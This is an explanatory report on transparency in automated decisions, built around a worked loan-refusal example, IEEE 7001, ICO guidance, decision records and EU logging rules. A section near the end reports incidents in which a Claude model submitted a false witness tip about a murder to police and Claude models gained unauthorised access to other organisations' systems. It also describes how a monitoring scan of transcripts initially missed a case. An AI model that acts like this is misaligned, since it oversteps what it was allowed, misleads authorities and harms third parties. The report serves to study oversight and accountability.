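# Explaining and tracing AI decisions: what transparency requires, and when a decision can be replicated or corrected

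## What it means for the basis of a decision to be discoverable

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide something about a person, or to help an employee or official decide it. The software may refuse a loan, score a worker or act on someone's behalf. It may be a scorecard with one line of arithmetic, a machine-learning model that derives its rules from past cases, or an agent built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps. Someone who gets a bad result may want to know why it happened, whether it would happen again and how to get it corrected. Researchers and regulators discuss most of these questions under the heading of transparency.

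### A refused loan

Take a lender that scores its applicants with a published formula:

Score = 500 + 0.05 × monthly income − 20 × open loans + 10 × years at address − 60 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 550 or more. One applicant earns 2,400 a month, has three open loans, has lived at her address for one year and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 500 + 120 − 60 + 10 − 60 = 510, so the lender refuses her. But the missed payment belongs to someone else. Without it, she scores 570 and gets the loan. The numbers are invented and a real scorecard would have more terms, but this is a fairly ordinary way to be refused.

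The decision starts with raw data: her application form, her payslips, and the file that a credit bureau (a company that collects borrowing histories) holds on her. Software uses this data to compute four features, the numbers that the model takes as input. The model, here the formula, combines the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The lender then acts on the result, for example by sending a letter or a payment, though at some lenders an employee must sign off first. A machine-learning model would be much harder to read than the formula, but the other stages would stay roughly the same.

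A fault at any of these stages can lead to a refusal. Suppose the applicant's correct score is 570 and only one fault occurs at a time.

| Stage | Fault | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The bureau puts another person's missed payment on her file | 510 | Refused |
| Features | She has worked for six months, and the software spreads her pay over twelve, which halves her income to 1,200 | 510 | Refused |
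| Model | A programmer enters the weight on open loans as 40 instead of 20 | 510 | Refused |
| Threshold | The lender forgets to remove an old cut-off of 600 | 570 | Refused |
| Action | The software pairs an approval with the refusal letter | 570 | Refusal letter |
| Human sign-off | An employee misreads the file and overrides the approval | 570 | Refused |

The faults in the data, the features and the model all produce the same score, 510, so the score alone can't show which one occurred. Yet they need different repairs and hurt different people. The stray missed payment lowers this applicant's score by 60 points, and may leave the person who really missed it with a score 60 points too high. The doubled weight lowers the score of everyone with an open loan. If the fault is in the threshold, the letter or the employee's override, the score is correct, and studying the model won't reveal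 the fault. With machine learning, the fault can also lie in the past cases from which the model got its weights.

### The IEEE principle and where it came from

The IEEE is an international association of engineers that also writes technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Its *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guidance document on what it calls autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), lists eight general principles. The fifth is transparency: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." The document gives non-binding advice to governments, companies and the public.

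In May 2016, a British House of Commons committee was taking evidence on robotics and AI. In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, asked the committee how anyone would investigate the logic behind an AI system's decision if it turned out to be disastrously wrong. He had in mind aviation, where people trust airliners partly because of good design and tough certification, and partly because investigators find out what happened when one crashes.

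Winfield saw two obstacles to doing the same for AI. The first was that engineers verify a critical system on the assumption that its behaviour won't change afterwards, and a system that keeps learning breaks that assumption. The second was the "black box" problem. Winfield held that nobody could look inside a trained neural network and learn why it made a particular decision, and suggested that developers might have to avoid such networks where the stakes were high. This claim was too strong, and Winfield later softened it. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) wrote only that transparency "might be very difficult to design in" for neural networks and for systems that learn continually.

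The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* reported that developers at the time rarely set up AI systems to give a reason for a particular decision. Its example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in a game with a move so odd that commentators took it for a malfunction. The committee thought the lack of a reason does no harm in a board game, but it was more worried about finance and medicine.

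Winfield was by then co-chair of the IEEE committee drafting the general principles. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) appeared as a draft for public discussion on 13 December of that year. Its chapter *General Principles* included the question "How can we ensure that AI/AS are transparent?" and called a system transparent if one can discover how and why it made a particular decision. The chapter used the word "always" under human rights, where it said only that if a system causes harm, it must always be possible to trace the root cause. A month later, Winfield dropped the restriction to harmful systems in a blog post, which set out the "radical proposition" that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. A second draft followed in December 2017, and the finished edition, with the sentence in its present form, on 25 March 2019. The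 two drafts drew 500 pages of comments, according to *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre some of whose staff contributed.

The comparison with aviation only partly applies to loans. A plane crash is obvious and routinely investigated, but a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal, and the applicant may assume that she did not qualify. Winfield's early examples were medical diagnosis and driverless cars, where harm is usually noticeable. Later, in the purpose text of its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, IEEE gave the example of a scoring system whose incorrect recommendation leads to a rejected loan application, and warned that without transparency it may be impossible to find out what went wrong.

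### What the sentence asks for

The hardest requirement is that the basis be discoverable for a particular decision. A lender that publishes an accurate description of how it scores people in general has not yet explained why it refused a particular applicant.

IEEE does not define "basis", but given the table above, it is sensible to read the term broadly, as the data, rules, model, settings and human steps that together produced the result. The same document lists what creators and operators should register about a system, including its intended use, training data, data sources, algorithms, model features, outputs and optimisation goals. A lender could register every item and still have no record of how a stranger's missed payment reached the applicant's file, because the list describes the system rather than the event she is asking about. The advice for accident investigators comes closer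 to covering such events, because it calls for secure storage of sensor and internal-state data, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder.

Making the basis of a decision discoverable is a weaker requirement than disclosing it. The basis is discoverable if someone entitled to know it can find it out afterwards, with the records and access they actually have. Under a separate principle, on competence, IEEE describes how this can fail. A machine-learning system might leave no clear record of the steps that brought it to its current state. Even where records exist, the system's operators might lack access to them or the expertise to decipher them. An applicant with only a refusal letter is even less likely to have either.

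The word "always" is hard to reconcile with two admissions in the text around it. IEEE grants that a task a system performs non-deterministically, so that the same input may give different outputs, "may defy simple explanation". It also grants that transparency may take up a significant portion of the resources for developing a system. The second admission is more a reason to expect resistance than an objection in principle. The first is more serious, and "always" is defensible only if finding the basis of a decision is different from having a simple explanation of it. The two plausibly are different, because a company can keep a record of every input, version and step of a decision that nobody can sum up in a paragraph.

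### Four questions about one decision

A person who asks for the basis of a decision may be asking what inputs the system used, how it got from them to the result, whether it would produce the same result again, or whether the result was right.

The lender can tell the applicant which inputs it used: an income of 2,400, three loans, one year, and one missed payment. It can also show her how it reached the result, since anyone can check the formula by hand and see that the missed payment lowered her result as much as her three loans together. If it repeats the calculation, it will get 510 again. The decision is still wrong, even though the rule is fully open and these answers are a complete and accurate account of what the lender's system did.

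The lender's decision is wrong because of who missed the payment, a fact outside the formula. Rereading the formula or running it again will not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the lender's data with a source the lender did not produce, such as the applicant's bank statements or the accounts of the creditor who reported the missed payment. The applicant is the person most likely to notice the mismatch, provided someone tells her that a missed payment counted against her. An explanation is useful because it shows her where to look, though this is a more modest use than people often have in mind.

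A bad process can also produce the right result. Suppose the lender had made a second mistake and read her income as 3,200. Her score would have been 500 + 160 − 60 + 10 − 60 = 550. She would have got the loan she should have had, but only because the two errors cancelled out, and an auditor who checked only outcomes would have passed the decision.

"Right" can mean that the lender applied its own rule to true facts, in which case correcting this applicant's file would settle the matter. It can also mean that the rule is a good one. Giving ten points for each year at an address may help predict who repays, or it may mostly penalise people who rent. Publishing the formula lets people argue about whether the rule is good, but correcting one applicant's file doesn't resolve that argument.

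### The basic terms

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. They add that each set has its own vague definition of transparency.

Under the IEEE principle, a system is transparent if it is possible to discover how and why it made a particular decision. Under the stricter definition in the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, the system or its designers must give stakeholders honest information about the causes of the decision, in a form that is meaningful to them. A lender that keeps perfect records but shows them to nobody might meet the IEEE principle and would still fail the draft standard.

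A model is usually called interpretable if a person can follow how it turns inputs into a result by examining the model itself. The loan formula is interpretable in this sense, and a large neural network mostly is not. But in an early draft on AI risk, NIST (2021), the US standards institute, called a system interpretable if its output is useful for making a meaningful decision, and used "explainability" for whether people can easily understand how the model operates.

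An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a result came out as it did. It can be plausible without being true, and even a true explanation can leave out a great deal. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use, and note that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

Replicating a decision means recomputing it from the same inputs and getting the same result. Replication is easy with the loan formula, but it would reproduce the applicant's wrongful refusal every time.

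Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. The applicant could raise her score to exactly 550 by paying off two of her loans, but she would be making up for a payment that somebody else missed.

Contesting means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking someone to review or reverse it. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* includes the ability to challenge outcomes among the purposes of transparency. The applicant contests her refusal when she tells the lender that the missed payment is not hers and asks it to decide again.

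## Deciding who needs to know what

When a lender uses an AI system to refuse a loan, the applicant needs to know what counted against her, such as a missed payment. The loan officer who has to defend the refusal needs the score and the main reasons for it, and a programmer looking for a wrong weight needs the code. No single document would serve all three well, so the lender has to work out who will need which information, and for what purpose, preferably before it builds or buys the system.

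*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a playbook for companies that face transparency rules, recommends that designers start with the people who have to understand the system, then consider what those people want to achieve, and only then choose a technical method. In one example, an applicant uses an explanation to appeal a loan rejection. The playbook classifies this as "recourse", although an appeal is really a way of contesting a decision. It also cautions that people within one group may differ on what makes transparency meaningful.

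### The five groups in IEEE 7001

IEEE published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on 4 March 2022. Designers and operators use it to make systems transparent to five groups of people, each with its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level requires a property that an assessor can check for. Winfield and colleagues, describing the 2021 draft, say that level 1 was roughly what well-designed systems already offered, while some higher levels depended on unfinished research. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published version keeps the five groups and five levels.

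Users have to understand what the system is doing and why, well enough to predict what it will do next. At level 1 they get a manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and at level 2 an interactive simulation. At level 3 they can ask the robot "why did you just do that?" and at level 4 "what would you do if…?", so someone in a care home could ask what the robot would do if she fell. The draft left level 5 undefined. A designer may skip a level here, for example by offering the simulation without the manual. Many chatbots can now fluently answer a "why" question, but the draft requires honest information, so an assessor would also have to check that the answer is true.

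The public and bystanders have not chosen to use the system, but they share spaces with it and take part in debates about whether to allow it. Level 1 requires the system to identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, since its sensors may well record passers-by.

Safety certifiers judge whether a system is fit for service by checking that the maker built it correctly and that it is the right system for the job. At the lower levels, they receive a technical specification and an account of how the maker tested the system. At level 3, they receive a simulation of the system. At higher levels, they may receive the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, this includes information about what the training data contains and where it came from.

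Investigators reconstruct what happened after something has gone wrong. Their levels are cumulative:

1. a recording of the robot's surroundings
2. a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements
3. the same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions added
4. the reasons for those decisions
5. tools for visualising the log

Level 4 is a big step up, because the reasons exist only inside the control system, where outside software can't normally reach them.

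Lawyers and expert witnesses give evidence in court or help to settle insurance claims. They draw on the information that users, certifiers and investigators have. The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concern the company, which needs certified quality management for level 1, an ethical risk assessment for level 2, working ethical governance processes for level 3, and complete audit trails of all of these for level 4.

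A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group. A robot with only a user manual would comply, so Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and they want makers to report a result for every group.

### Specifying and assessing

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Specification sets the required transparency levels before or during design, and a System Transparency Assessment measures an existing system's levels. An ethical risk assessment, which lists the harms a system could cause, guides the choice of levels.

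Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with a fictional company, nextVac, that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for both users and the public. Users get a manual and an interactive guide. For the public, the cleaner must look like a machine, signal what it is doing with lights and sounds, and show where its sensors are, and the company must publish what data it stores. Certifiers get level 3, which includes a simulation. Investigators also get level 3, a log that records high-level decisions but no personal data. Lawyers get level 4, because the company already keeps audit trails.

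The company also records why it doesn't make the cleaner more transparent. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which the lights and sounds already indicate. It doesn't log the reasons for the cleaner's actions because the cleaner does so little and never learns. These notes may be the most useful part of the exercise, since critics can dispute the specific reasons given.

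Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for each of the other groups. For investigators, they assume that the designers have added a data recorder, as an earlier risk assessment recommended. Without one, investigating an accident would be nearly impossible.

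### The loan system

The standard covers loan recommendation systems, and the obvious user is the loan officer. At level 3, the officer could ask why the applicant scored 510 and see the four terms of the formula, including the 60 points for the missed payment. At level 4, the officer could ask what the applicant would score without the missed payment, and get 570. A programmer could add both levels to a scorecard in an afternoon, although they were beyond the state of the art for robots in 2021.

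The applicant is harder to place. She doesn't operate the software and may never see it, so she is not a user in the ordinary sense. If she counts as a member of the public, she learns from the first two levels that a machine was involved and what data the lender keeps, but not why it refused her. An investigator with a good log could trace the stray payment to her file, but nobody opens an accident investigation into an ordinary refusal. The gap is odd, given that IEEE uses a wrongly rejected loan application to explain why the standard is needed.

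A lender could close the gap by broadening the definition of "user" to include the applicant or by adding a sixth group. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has one heading for "users and affected persons" and another for experts. The first heading covers the applicant, but it groups her with the loan officer, who needs different information.

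The five groups leave out developers because the standard treats them as suppliers of transparency. But to repair a fault, a developer needs to know from the lender which decisions went wrong, and a lender that bought its model needs the developer to explain how it works and where it fails. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often not in the best position to spot risks. A specification for the loan system should therefore also cover what the developer and the lender owe each other.

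| Audience | What they must be able to do | What they need | Nearest IEEE group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (the affected person) | Spot a wrong fact; decide whether to contest the refusal or apply again later | Notice that software scored her; the values it used and their sources; what counted against her; whom to ask for a review | None |
| Loan officer | Accept or override the result; explain it to the applicant | Score, inputs, main reasons, known weaknesses, answers to "what if" | Users |
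| Auditor | Check that the lender followed its rule, and whether the rule is fair | Formula and weights, test results, records of individual decisions and overrides | Certifiers and investigators |
| Developer | Find and repair the fault | Code, versions, training data, logs, reports of wrong decisions | None |
| Lawyer or expert witness | Give evidence in a dispute | The auditor's material, risk assessments, audit trails | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
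| Public | Debate whether lenders should use such a rule | What the system does, what data it collects, the rule in outline | Public and bystanders |

### The Information Commissioner's six types

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, starts from the content of an explanation. It wrote its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute and published it in May 2020, as Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year*, recalls. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types:

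- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for the decision in plain language.
- A responsibility explanation tells people who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- A data explanation covers what data went into the decision and where it came from.
- A fairness explanation describes the steps taken against bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment.
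- A safety and performance explanation covers accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.
- An impact explanation deals with the effects on the person and on society.

The six types are still current, but the ICO is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a separate draft of 31 March, covers significant decisions made without meaningful human input. It will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which had not yet been published when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) appeared on 13 November.

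Within each type, the ICO distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in one case. The applicant mainly needs an outcome-based explanation, because even a well-run lender can base her score on a stranger's missed payment.

The ICO's *Task 1*, a chapter on choosing among the types of explanation, puts rationale and responsibility first in most cases. The organisation using the AI then adds others according to the sector and the possible harm. The ICO adds fairness for software that filters job applications, and safety and performance for software that helps a radiologist find cancer. It says a data explanation "might also be helpful" to the job applicant. This seems too weak for loans. If the software has wrongly halved an applicant's monthly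 income to 1,200, "Your income was too low" is an accurate rationale, and she might well believe it, but she would see the error if she were told which income figure the software used.

The ICO's audiences suit a lender better than IEEE's do. They are the staff who pass on a decision, the people it affects (with particular thought for children and vulnerable groups), and auditors or other reviewers. But the ICO has no scale, so a lender could claim to have given a data explanation after naming only the credit bureau. IEEE's method helps here by turning a general aim into a requirement that someone can check. For instance, the lender could require every refusal letter to list each input value and its source.

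### Where the audiences' interests conflict

More detail can make an explanation harder to understand. In its 2026 draft, the ICO tells organisations not to give people "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. But simplifying can also mislead people. The IEEE 7001 working group debated whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed an explanation, since an explanation adds an interpretation that may be biased or wrong. A lender can partly avoid these problems by sending a short letter and offering the full list of inputs to anyone who asks.

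The ICO's *Benefits and risks* offers a more doubtful remedy. It suggests that when fairness or physical wellbeing is the central issue and the rationale is hard to convey, explanations about fairness and safety can reassure people without covering the rationale in depth. They may well reassure people, but the applicant has good reason not to feel reassured, and a statement about the lender's average accuracy won't help her find the stray payment.

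People may also use what they learn to game the system. If the lender publishes its weights, the applicant can see that she is 40 points short. She could make up the difference by paying off two loans, which the lender should welcome, or by claiming five years at her address when she has lived there for one. The lender can catch the false claim by checking addresses, so it doesn't need to hide the formula. The ICO accepts a stronger case for secrecy in fraud detection, but still wants organisations to explain as much as they can. Elsewhere it sees relatively few risks, and tells organisations to start from full openness and document their reasons for any limit.

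Privacy is a more awkward problem in this example because the missed payment is another person's data. The applicant needs enough detail to recognise that it isn't hers, perhaps the creditor's name and the month. Anything more, such as a full account history, could expose the other person's finances. The lender can't know it is disclosing someone else's data until the applicant tells it.

Trade secrets should cause less trouble than companies tend to fear. The ICO doesn't think the explanations it describes would normally reveal any, since none of them requires disclosing source code, and it lets organisations withhold feature weights if they justify doing so. The applicant doesn't need the weights, because she only has to know that the lender took a missed payment into account. The auditor does need them, but can examine them under a duty of confidentiality.

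### What people ask for

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of end-users thought that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Priorities also shifted with the situation, which is a reason to specify transparency for each use and not just for each type of person.

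Survey respondents also rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, plain-language explanations, independent audits and ways to seek recourse, and reported whether a tool they used had them. The gap between importance and availability was much larger for end-users than for builders. The researchers excluded "unsure" answers from the availability figure, although someone who can't tell whether a tool offers any recourse is not well served. They also recruited partly through personal contacts, and they asked about using generative AI, which differs from being subject to a decision such as a loan refusal.

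Evidence about automated decisions is less specific. In a May 2026 impact assessment, the ICO reported that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, but this figure doesn't show which facts people would want after a refusal. Employers often fail to supply even basic information. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated decisions in recruitment and, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, found critical deficiencies in transparency and other areas.

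Surveys of what people ask for can also miss those who don't know there is anything to ask about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. An applicant who assumes a bank employee read her file and turned her down has no reason to request the data a scoring system used, so the lender has to tell her about the system first.

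## Keeping a record of each decision

A lender can explain or correct a refusal only if it has kept the right information. A decision record is the stored set of inputs, versions, settings, outputs and human actions needed to reconstruct one decision later. The lender has to write it when the decision is made, because a year later the credit bureau may have corrected its file, a programmer may have changed the weights, and the loan officer will probably have forgotten the case.

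### What the record must hold

Suppose the lender refused the applicant on 4 May 2026. Its record might look like this, with invented details as before.

| Item | Question it answers | The applicant's record |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | What did the lender have to go on? | Payslips for 2,400 a month; three open loans; one year at address; one missed payment |
| Source of each input | Where did each value come from, and what ties it to her? | Income: her payslips. Address: her form. Loans: bureau, matched on name and date of birth. Missed payment: bureau, reported by a card company for September 2024, matched on surname and current address only |
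| Preprocessing | How did software turn the data into features? | Pay averaged over the six months she has worked |
| Input as used | Which numbers went into the model? | 2,400; 3; 1; 1 |
| Model version | Which rule produced the score? | Scorecard 4.2: base 500, weights 0.05, −20, 10 and −60 |
| Threshold and settings | What score did she need, and which options were switched on? | 550; standard personal loan |
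| Output | What was the result? | 510, refuse |
| Human review | Who checked it, and what did they change? | One loan officer; no change |
| Action | What did the lender then do? | Sent refusal letter |

The model used the same numbers that the lender received, the weights and the sum are correct, and the letter agrees with the output. An auditor would find a problem only in the source line, which shows that the bureau tied the missed payment to her by surname and address alone, and that the payment fell due in September 2024, when she lived somewhere else. This is a good reason to ring the card company, though it doesn't prove that the debt is another person's.

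The other lines help identify other faults, including those that produce the same score of 510. If the income had been halved, the record would show 2,400 received and 1,200 used. If the weight on open loans had been doubled, the model line would show 40. If an employee had overridden an approval, the output and the action would differ, and the review line would show who was responsible.

Some of these items are easy to store badly. The lender should keep a copy of the bureau's file, because a link would lead to data the lender never saw if the bureau later corrected it. A version number is useless if the lender has deleted that version. A note such as "reviewed, no change" doesn't show whether the officer opened the file, so the record should also include what the officer looked at and for how long.

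### Records for language-model agents

Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with an agent built on a language model, which looks up the applicant's file, reads the lending policy and recommends a decision. Its record needs everything in the table, and also:

- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the lender gives the model before any conversation starts
- each document that the agent retrieved, in the version it retrieved
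- each tool call, meaning a request from the model to other software such as the bureau's database, with the exact request, the reply and the time
- the exact version of the model and of the software around it
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words

The conversation alone may not show what caused a decision. Suppose a loan officer asks whether to lend to an applicant, and the agent recommends refusal because of a missed payment. The same exchange could result from a wrong file at the credit bureau, an outdated lending policy, a system prompt that rules out anyone with a missed payment, or software that cut off a long document just before a note correcting the payment record. The lender can't count on finding out which by asking the agent again, because a language model may give a different answer to the same question.

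A conversation is also poor evidence of what the agent did, because the agent may report that it has sent a letter when the tool call failed. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a general book on governing such systems, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish between a model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. They call for a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect. When several agents share a task, the chain has one entry for every handoff between them.

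The record should include handoffs between agents, because details can be lost there. If one agent reads the bureau's file and passes a summary to a second agent, the summary may well be reduced to "one missed payment", leaving out the card company, the month and the weak match. The second agent would then have no way to notice the problem. Without an entry for the handoff, an investigator might blame the second agent for missing a detail it never received.

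### Making the record hard to alter

A lender that faces a complaint has a motive to alter its records. A time stamp on each entry helps a little, but whoever controls the computer can usually change the time stamp too.

A stronger method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, while a change to a single digit gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, it is impractical to find a second file that gives the same string. The lender can chain its records together by including the previous hash in each new one:

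hash of entry n = H(record n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone later edits the applicant's record so that the bureau appears to have matched her date of birth, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The lender could still recompute the whole chain, since it owns the computers. To rule this out, it has to regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service, which records when it arrived.

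Publishing a plain hash can give away secrets. If a record contained only a score, anyone could hash the few hundred possible scores and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number, r:

commitment = H(record, r)

The lender publishes the commitment and keeps the record and r private. In a dispute, it reveals both to the applicant or a court, who can recompute the hash and check that it matches the commitment. The lender can't substitute a different record at that stage, and until then outsiders can't recover the applicant's data from the commitment.

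*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed committing to the decision rule in the same way. The aim was a more flexible approach than total transparency, which may expose private information or help tax cheats avoid being selected for audit. A tax authority could commit to its selection rule before it sees the year's returns. It could then publish a zero-knowledge proof (a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true) to show that it selected a particular taxpayer by applying that rule to their return. The rule would stay secret, but the authority couldn't invent one afterwards to justify its choice.

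*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar methods to court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and technology companies would publish commitments to what they do without alerting the target. The loan formula wouldn't need the proofs, because the lender publishes its rule and an auditor with the record can check the sum on paper. A commitment to each record would still be useful, and making one takes almost no effort.

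Chaining records together with hashes doesn't make them accurate. If the lender mistakenly attributes a stranger's missed payment to the applicant, the chain preserves that error as securely as a correct entry. Hashes also can't help if the lender never recorded the decision. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions, and printing the commitment on the refusal letter would let the applicant check it against any record the lender later produces.

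Missing entries are also a concern with robots. In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state, so nobody would have to decide during an accident which events were worth keeping. Winfield and colleagues later called such a recorder essential in autonomous systems. Lending software could apply the same idea by automatically writing a record for every application, including those nobody expects to cause trouble.

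### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

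These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a week before then delayed them. The National Law Review reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

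Even then, the Act will leave lenders a lot of freedom over what to log. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A lender could plausibly satisfy Article 12 by logging every score and every change of version, yet have no line giving the source of the missed payment.

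Six months is also short. The applicant may only learn of the stray payment when a second lender refuses her a year later. By then the first lender may have deleted the record that would explain its own refusal, which would make any right to an explanation of little use to her.

### Retention and privacy

Organisations have good reasons not to keep every record forever. The applicant's record contains her income, debts and address history, along with a stranger's missed payment, and a thief or a curious employee could read all of it. EU data protection law requires organisations to hold personal data no longer than they need it. Agents worsen the conflict between keeping full records and protecting privacy, because a full log of what an agent retrieved may include other people's emails and files that were irrelevant to the decision.

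The fictional vacuum-cleaner company in the IEEE example avoided the problem by logging no personal data. A lender can't, because it bases its decision on personal data. It can limit who may open the records and remove documents that an agent retrieved but that didn't affect the result, although with a language model it is hard to tell which documents those are. A sensible rule would be to keep the full record while the applicant can still complain or sue, and to suspend deletion as soon as she does. Early deletion protects her privacy but destroys evidence of the lender's mistakes, so the lender shouldn't choose the deletion date alone.

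Commitments help here too. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a design for government record-keeping, combines protection against back-dating with "accountable deletion". A lender could use a simpler version of this. When a record is due for deletion, the lender deletes it and the random number r, keeps the commitment, and notes who deleted the record and why. The commitment can't be used to recover the applicant's data, but it still shows that a record existed.

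### Logs that nobody has read

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, it found a form and filled it in as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street in question. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

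The police had also stored the tip. After Anthropic alerted them, they found it in their website's records, labelled as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Both organisations had a record of the event, but neither knew about it for 72 days. The spam label luckily kept the tip from homicide investigators, but it also made it less likely that anyone would ask where the tip came from.

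Anthropic was reading its logs during this time. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic looked first for severe incidents, and only later for milder cases in which a model had interacted with real websites in unintended ways.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for severe incidents that at first missed a case. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of them. In August, staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case in it, from January. Anthropic then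 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four. No team of people could have read that many, so the result depends heavily on how accurate the first pass and Claude's review were.

Once someone had found the false tip, the stored instructions revealed a gap that the police's copy of the tip could not have. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the tip among sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and rates the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal.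 But as Rijo notes, it doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how common such actions are. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch this behaviour reliably.

A lender with a scorecard has a much easier job, because its records all have the same fields. One query could list every pending refusal in which the bureau had matched a missed payment to the applicant without a date of birth, and an employee could check those cases before the letters went out. The refusal based on the stray payment would have been on the list on 4 May.

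## Running a decision again to see if it comes out the same

With a complete record, either the lender or an outsider, such as the applicant or an auditor, can run a decision again. The lender can repeat its own run by loading the stored inputs into a working copy of the software version it used. An outsider can work out the result independently, but needs someone to hand over the inputs and the rule. If the outsider is the applicant, the rule also has to be simple enough for her to apply.

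The outsider's check catches more faults. In this table, the auditor starts from the applicant's payslips, the bureau's file and the published formula. The table takes the faults from the opening example one at a time, and the correct result is 570 and an approval.

| Fault | Original result | Lender runs its software again | Auditor recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software halves her income | 510, refused | 510, refuse | 570, approve |
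| Programmer doubles the weight on open loans | 510, refused | 510, refuse | 570, approve |
| Lender forgets to remove an old cut-off of 600 | 570, refused | 570, refuse | 570, approve |
| Employee overrides an approval | 570, refused | 570, approve | 570, approve |
| Bureau puts another person's missed payment on her file | 510, refused | 510, refuse | 510, refuse |

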